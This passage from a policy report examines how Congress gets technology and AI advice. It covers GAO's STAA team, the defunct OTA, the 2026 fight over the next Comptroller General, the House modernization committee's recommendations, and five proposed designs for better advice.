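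The memory of OTA affected where Congress put its replacement. In 2019 the Republican Bill Posey was still accusing OTA of having published biased studies, and many members were wary of a new independent office. In Graves's words, Congress "chose the path of least resistance" and funded a team inside GAO. That team adopted GAO's caution. Don Kettl, a former dean of the University of Maryland's public policy school, told Washington Monthly that when GAO's staff get a request meant to embarrass a rival, they narrow the question, let it wait in a queue, or answer with other people's words. Kettl sees this as protection. Neumann says lawmakers appreciate that STAA offers several options and leaves the choice to them.

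But caution did not save OTA, which stopped making policy recommendations after its first assessment. GAO's size may protect STAA better. GAO lost about a fifth of its staff between 1994 and 1996 but survived. But GAO's quarrels can also hurt STAA. The 2025 proposal would have badly hurt the team, although neither Cole's reasons nor DeLauro's were about its technology work.

STAA's support in Congress is also somewhat narrow, as OTA's was. It advises few individual members' offices, and they would offer little protection if party control changed and new chairs wanted cuts.

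### The change of Comptroller General

Dodaro's 15-year term as Comptroller General ended in December 2025, and Brown has led GAO in an acting role since then. The change matters for STAA because the Comptroller General decides which studies GAO starts on its own. Graves and Schuman noted in 2020 that Dodaro strongly backed the team, but they were unsure whether his support would secure its resources and independence in the long run.

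The usual process for choosing GAO's leader is meant to be nonpartisan. A commission of congressional and committee leaders from both parties recommends at least three candidates to the president, who nominates one for the Senate to confirm. The commission's previous search took more than a year. In November 2026, members had 24 hours to find candidates (Heckman, *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader*, 2026), and leading Democrats called the process a "sham."

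President Trump then chose Eric Ueland, deputy director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), to lead GAO, according to Heckman (2026), in *Trump taps OMB deputy to lead GAO amid rushed selection process*. GAO has investigated OMB for withholding funds, and OMB's director, Russ Vought, has dismissed GAO's findings as "non-events with no consequence." Ueland promised to oversee the administration he had helped run, and said he had discussed his interest in the job very little with Vought. Heckman and Newhouse (2026) quote him in their title, *'I'm not here as a plant'*.

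A Senate committee had advanced Ueland's nomination by December 1, 2026. *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026) reports that Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican who has twice sponsored bills to revive OTA, is keeping Ueland out of a group of nominees that the Senate will confirm together. Ueland would therefore need a separate vote. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, has said that a Democratic majority would follow a bipartisan process, according to *Trump's pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress* (Heckman, 2026).

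The fight over Ueland is mainly about whether GAO will keep challenging the White House on spending, not about technology. But whoever is confirmed could serve until about 2041. Dodaro set up STAA on his own authority, so a successor could probably shrink it, or stop it from starting its own AI studies, without a change in the law.

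## What did the House modernization committee and others recommend, and what came of it?

The House of Representatives created the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress in January 2019, the same month that Dodaro set up STAA. The committee had six Republicans and six Democrats. A recommendation needed two-thirds of the vote, so neither party could pass one alone. The House planned for the committee to last a year but extended it twice, and by the end of 2022 it had made 202 recommendations on subjects from payroll to technology.

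The committee had no legislative authority, although the subcommittee that replaced it does, according to the House Administration Subcommittee on Modernization's *Modernization Efforts in the U.S. House of Representatives* (2024). The committee therefore relied on House officers, other committees, party leaders or agencies such as GAO to act on its recommendations.

### From reviving OTA to strengthening GAO

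In July 2019 the committee voted unanimously to "reestablish an improved Office of Technology Assessment," FedScoop reported at the time. This is Recommendation 17 in later lists.

The improved office would have given members' offices nonpartisan analysis of technology policy, much as OTA had done for committees. It would also have helped the House choose and test technology for its own use. Lawmakers who wanted advice on AI bills would have needed only the analysis. The Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress' *Final Report* (2022) renames the proposed office the Congressional Technology and Innovation Lab and lists it with recommendations on House computer services and software vendors.

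STAA doubled in size over the next two years. In October 2021 the committee questioned Dodaro and the heads of CRS and the Congressional Budget Office, and then a panel of outside experts. One of those experts, Graves (2021), gave the most detailed plan for STAA in *Lincoln Testifies on Modernizing Congressional Oversight and S&T Resources*. On December 8 the committee recommended, by voice vote, that Congress authorize STAA and make it a permanent part of GAO. This became Recommendation 141.

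In *Recommendations to Foster Collaboration and Civility in Congress* (2022), the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress reasoned that STAA had taken on more work, but no authorizing law had defined its mission or how it would operate within GAO in the long run. The committee wanted lawmakers to decide the team's powers, structure, oversight and funding, in consultation with the House Science Committee. The select committee left the details to lawmakers and did not endorse Graves's specific proposals.

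It also wrote that Congress needed this support "in the absence of a reestablished" OTA, which suggests it saw STAA as a substitute. In a footnote to its final report, it added that authorizing STAA could "approximate the intent" of the earlier recommendation. But it never withdrew that recommendation, so both recommendations are now on the House's list.

### What authorization would change

If Congress authorized STAA in statute, a new Comptroller General could no longer close it without a change in the law. The statute could also give STAA powers that GAO can't grant on its own, or require GAO to let STAA choose some of its subjects.

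Authorization would not guarantee funding, though, as OTA's closing showed. The cut the House committee proposed in 2025 would have threatened an authorized STAA almost as much as it threatened the existing one.

The recommendation would therefore protect STAA from GAO's leaders more than from Congress. In 2021 that protection may have seemed unnecessary, because Dodaro supported the team and had four years left in his term. It matters more now because the Senate is considering Ueland, whose plans for STAA are unknown.

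### What became of the recommendations

The House's overall totals make its progress look better than it was on these two recommendations. In August 2026, Roll Call's *'A forever project'* (2026) reported that the subcommittee counted 152 recommendations as closed, 71 of them fully implemented. A recommendation can also count as closed if a House office has started work on it or the subcommittee has decided it is unworkable.

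In December 2022 the Select Committee listed the OTA recommendation as open but partially implemented. It credited STAA for its assessments, primers and staff training, but wrote that full implementation would require a decision to create an office "more dedicated to testing of House technology." By that standard, only the in-house laboratory was missing. The House has since built something similar. Its House Digital Service, created in 2022, develops software and runs a testing program for it. The subcommittee could therefore close Recommendation 17 even if no one revives OTA.

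The recommendation to authorize STAA has made less progress. The Levin Center, an oversight center at Wayne State University's law school, compiled *Modernization Committee Recommendations* in March 2024. That list describes the recommendation as open and in need of more support. Neither recommendation appears in the Committee on House Administration's *Recommendations Closed in the 119th Congress*, which covers January 2025 to mid-2026. Unless the subcommittee closed them later in 2024, both are still open, and there is no sign that Congress has passed a law authorizing STAA.

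Part of the explanation may be that the subcommittee can't carry out all the recommendations alone. According to the Committee on House Administration's *Modernization & Innovation* page, 18 of the recommendations still open belong to other committees or need action by House leaders. The OTA recommendation is probably one of them, since the Select Committee made House leaders and GAO responsible for it.

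The subcommittee has had chances to do more. In September 2023 it held a hearing on modernizing GAO, with testimony from Dan Lips, who had written proposals for STAA with Graves, and from two former GAO officials, Persons and Blockwood. The day before, four House Democrats sent the subcommittee a letter asking it to consider options beyond GAO, including OTA (Office of Rep. Mark Takano, 2023). They pointed to the "frenzy" over AI that followed ChatGPT and warned that companies would fill the gaps in lawmakers' expertise. The House passed two bills that the subcommittee wrote in that Congress, but both concerned CRS.

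GAO made more progress where it could act without a new law. The Select Committee had asked it to reach out to more congressional offices, to report each year on the savings agencies were missing by not following its recommendations, and to suggest, in a second report, legislation that would address the most important recommendations. Graves had proposed both reports in his testimony. By December 2024 GAO was producing them and had assigned a senior official to each member's office. These changes make GAO easier to use, but they do little to make STAA more independent or give it more AI specialists.

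Attempts to revive OTA by law have also stalled. LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023) page shows a July 2023 House bill with 11 sponsors, all Democrats. It would have renamed OTA the Congressional Office of Technology and revised its duties. The sponsors' summary, *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*, from Rep. Mark Takano's office, mentions AI and data privacy as reasons to act. The bill went to the House Administration Committee and died when that Congress ended in January 2025. The idea has had some Republican support in the Senate, where Tillis sponsored similar bills, but he is retiring.

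It is unclear whether anyone has introduced a bill to revive OTA or authorize STAA since then. Any such bill has only about a month left to pass, because the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Five designs for better advice

Congress has at least five proposals to choose from, and some of them could work together.

| Design | What it would mainly fix | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
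| STAA with its own hiring powers, budget line and advisory board | Slow hiring and weak ties to lawmakers | STAA could lose the help of GAO's other experts |
| A law giving STAA the kind of independence CRS has | Interference from the rest of GAO | Political pressure would remain |
| A revived OTA | Dependence on an audit agency | Cost, duplication and party attacks |
| A smaller second office beside STAA | Weak advice on regulating private technology | The two offices' subjects would overlap |
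| A science adviser and a coordinating council | Poor coordination and little horizon scanning | It would add few in-depth studies |

**A stronger STAA.** Graves wanted STAA to do its own hiring and purchasing. This could help it recruit good AI candidates, who may not wait for a slow process, but it would not raise salaries. Graves and Lips also wanted STAA to bring in outside experts for short projects, as OTA had. STAA already has the legal authority to do that, so it could recruit people with recent AI development experience without waiting for Congress.

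A separate budget line would show Congress how much GAO spends on STAA. It would also give opponents a specific amount to cut, and having a separate budget did not protect OTA. Graves's proposed board, with members from both parties and both chambers, would advise STAA on requests from Congress but, unlike OTA's board, would not control the studies. The board could win STAA more allies, though OTA's board included Grassley and other senior lawmakers and still failed to save OTA.

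Graves also wanted a Senate-confirmed chief science and technology adviser to oversee STAA. Judging by the fight over Ueland, this could expose the team to more party conflict. He suggested separately that STAA continuously update its assessments of major subjects, and gave AI as an example. GAO could do that without a new law, and it would address the problem of assessments going out of date.

CRS is part of the Library of Congress, but the law requires the Librarian to give it "complete research independence and the maximum practicable administrative independence." Graves proposed a similar arrangement for STAA, in which GAO would still handle services such as payroll but STAA would have more control over its research. This would cost little and would directly address the concern that audit habits shape STAA's work.

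CRS's experience suggests that such a law can't do everything. CRS already had legal independence when the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress issued its final report. The report described concerns, drawn from Kosar's work, that disputes over what counts as neutral had frustrated analysts at Congress's support agencies and kept them from reaching firm conclusions. Some of STAA's caution may therefore come from serving two parties hostile to each other, and would remain even if GAO's auditors had no influence over the team.

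To revive OTA, Congress would only need to fund it and appoint lawmakers to its board, because the law that created the office is still in force. This would give Congress a separate agency whose only job was to study technology.

Cost is a serious obstacle. Graves's estimate of nearly $100 million a year is more than double OTA's last budget, which would be about $45 million in today's dollars. He is probably right that adjusting the old budget for inflation gives too low a figure, since OTA never had to compete with AI companies for staff. His estimate is about 12 percent of GAO's budget and about 25 times the $4 million that the House's modernization account received for fiscal year 2026.

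Congress would also pay for a second set of technology assessments unless it moved some of STAA's work to the new office. Republicans could see a revived OTA as a Democratic project, especially if its House sponsors were again all Democrats. OTA's old model would also be no faster than STAA's.

Graves and Schuman's plan would leave federal programs to STAA and have a smaller new office cover private technology. This would avoid much of the duplication and cost less than a full OTA.

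The division would be hard to maintain with AI, because federal agencies buy the same models that companies sell to everyone else. A study of how to test those models would help with both regulating companies and deciding what the government should buy. The two offices would need a clear rule for sharing such subjects, or they would compete for requests and for the same few experts.

**A science adviser and council.** The NAPA report recommended a more modest plan: strengthening GAO and CRS and creating an office for a congressional science and technology adviser. The office would scan for emerging issues and help committees recruit their own science advisers. A council would coordinate the office's work with that of GAO and CRS, and this part of the plan addresses the duplication problem most directly. But the adviser would need the trust of both parties and would depend on other agencies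 for most detailed research.

Congress followed only part of this advice. In their 2023 letter, Takano and his colleagues noted that Congress had increased funding for GAO and CRS but had not created the new office.

### Who would use the advice?

NAPA's plan also addressed Congress's shortage of people who can use technical advice, a problem the other designs mostly leave alone. A committee with no one who understands how developers train and test AI models will struggle to request the right study or turn its findings into a bill.

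House members' personal offices averaged 16.75 staff in 2025, according to the Committee on House Administration, and those staff cover every subject. The House allows up to 22 per office, but fewer than 10 offices had 21 or 22. The committee noted that offices would have difficulty paying for more people without larger budgets. Raising the limit alone would therefore add few staff.

SoRelle Gaynor, a former Select Committee staff member now at the University of Virginia, pointed Roll Call to a proposal to give every committee a few permanent, nonpartisan experts who would keep their jobs when the majority changed. For AI, this could be as valuable as a larger STAA, because the experts would know what their committee was drafting and could ask GAO for help early. But it would cost money, and committee chairs might not want staff they could not replace.

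### Why Congress has not acted

Kosar blames a lack of will in Congress, while Graves thinks Congress chose the easier option in 2019. The two views are compatible, since STAA let Congress respond to complaints about its lack of expertise without reopening the fight over OTA, which probably made further action seem less urgent.

People closer to the modernization effort disagree about whether money is the main obstacle. J.D. Rackey, another former Select Committee staff member, told Roll Call that the biggest obstacle was how little Congress spends on itself, particularly on committees and support agencies. Stephanie Bice, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee, said, "I don't think it's a money issue." She was talking mainly about technology for House offices, where choosing a suitable product can be harder than paying for it. Rackey has the better case on AI advice, because specialists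 are expensive and every large proposal depends on hiring them. But money doesn't explain why Congress has not authorized STAA, which would cost very little. That delay has more to do with priorities, and Gaynor says the Select Committee's harder questions no longer "have as much of a home."

In August 2026, the subcommittee asked for new ideas to guide its work over the next few years. It wanted bipartisan or nonpartisan proposals and excluded any that would change the budget and appropriations process. A plan to authorize STAA could meet those terms, although another committee might have to approve it. The subcommittee promised a fall update on the submissions.
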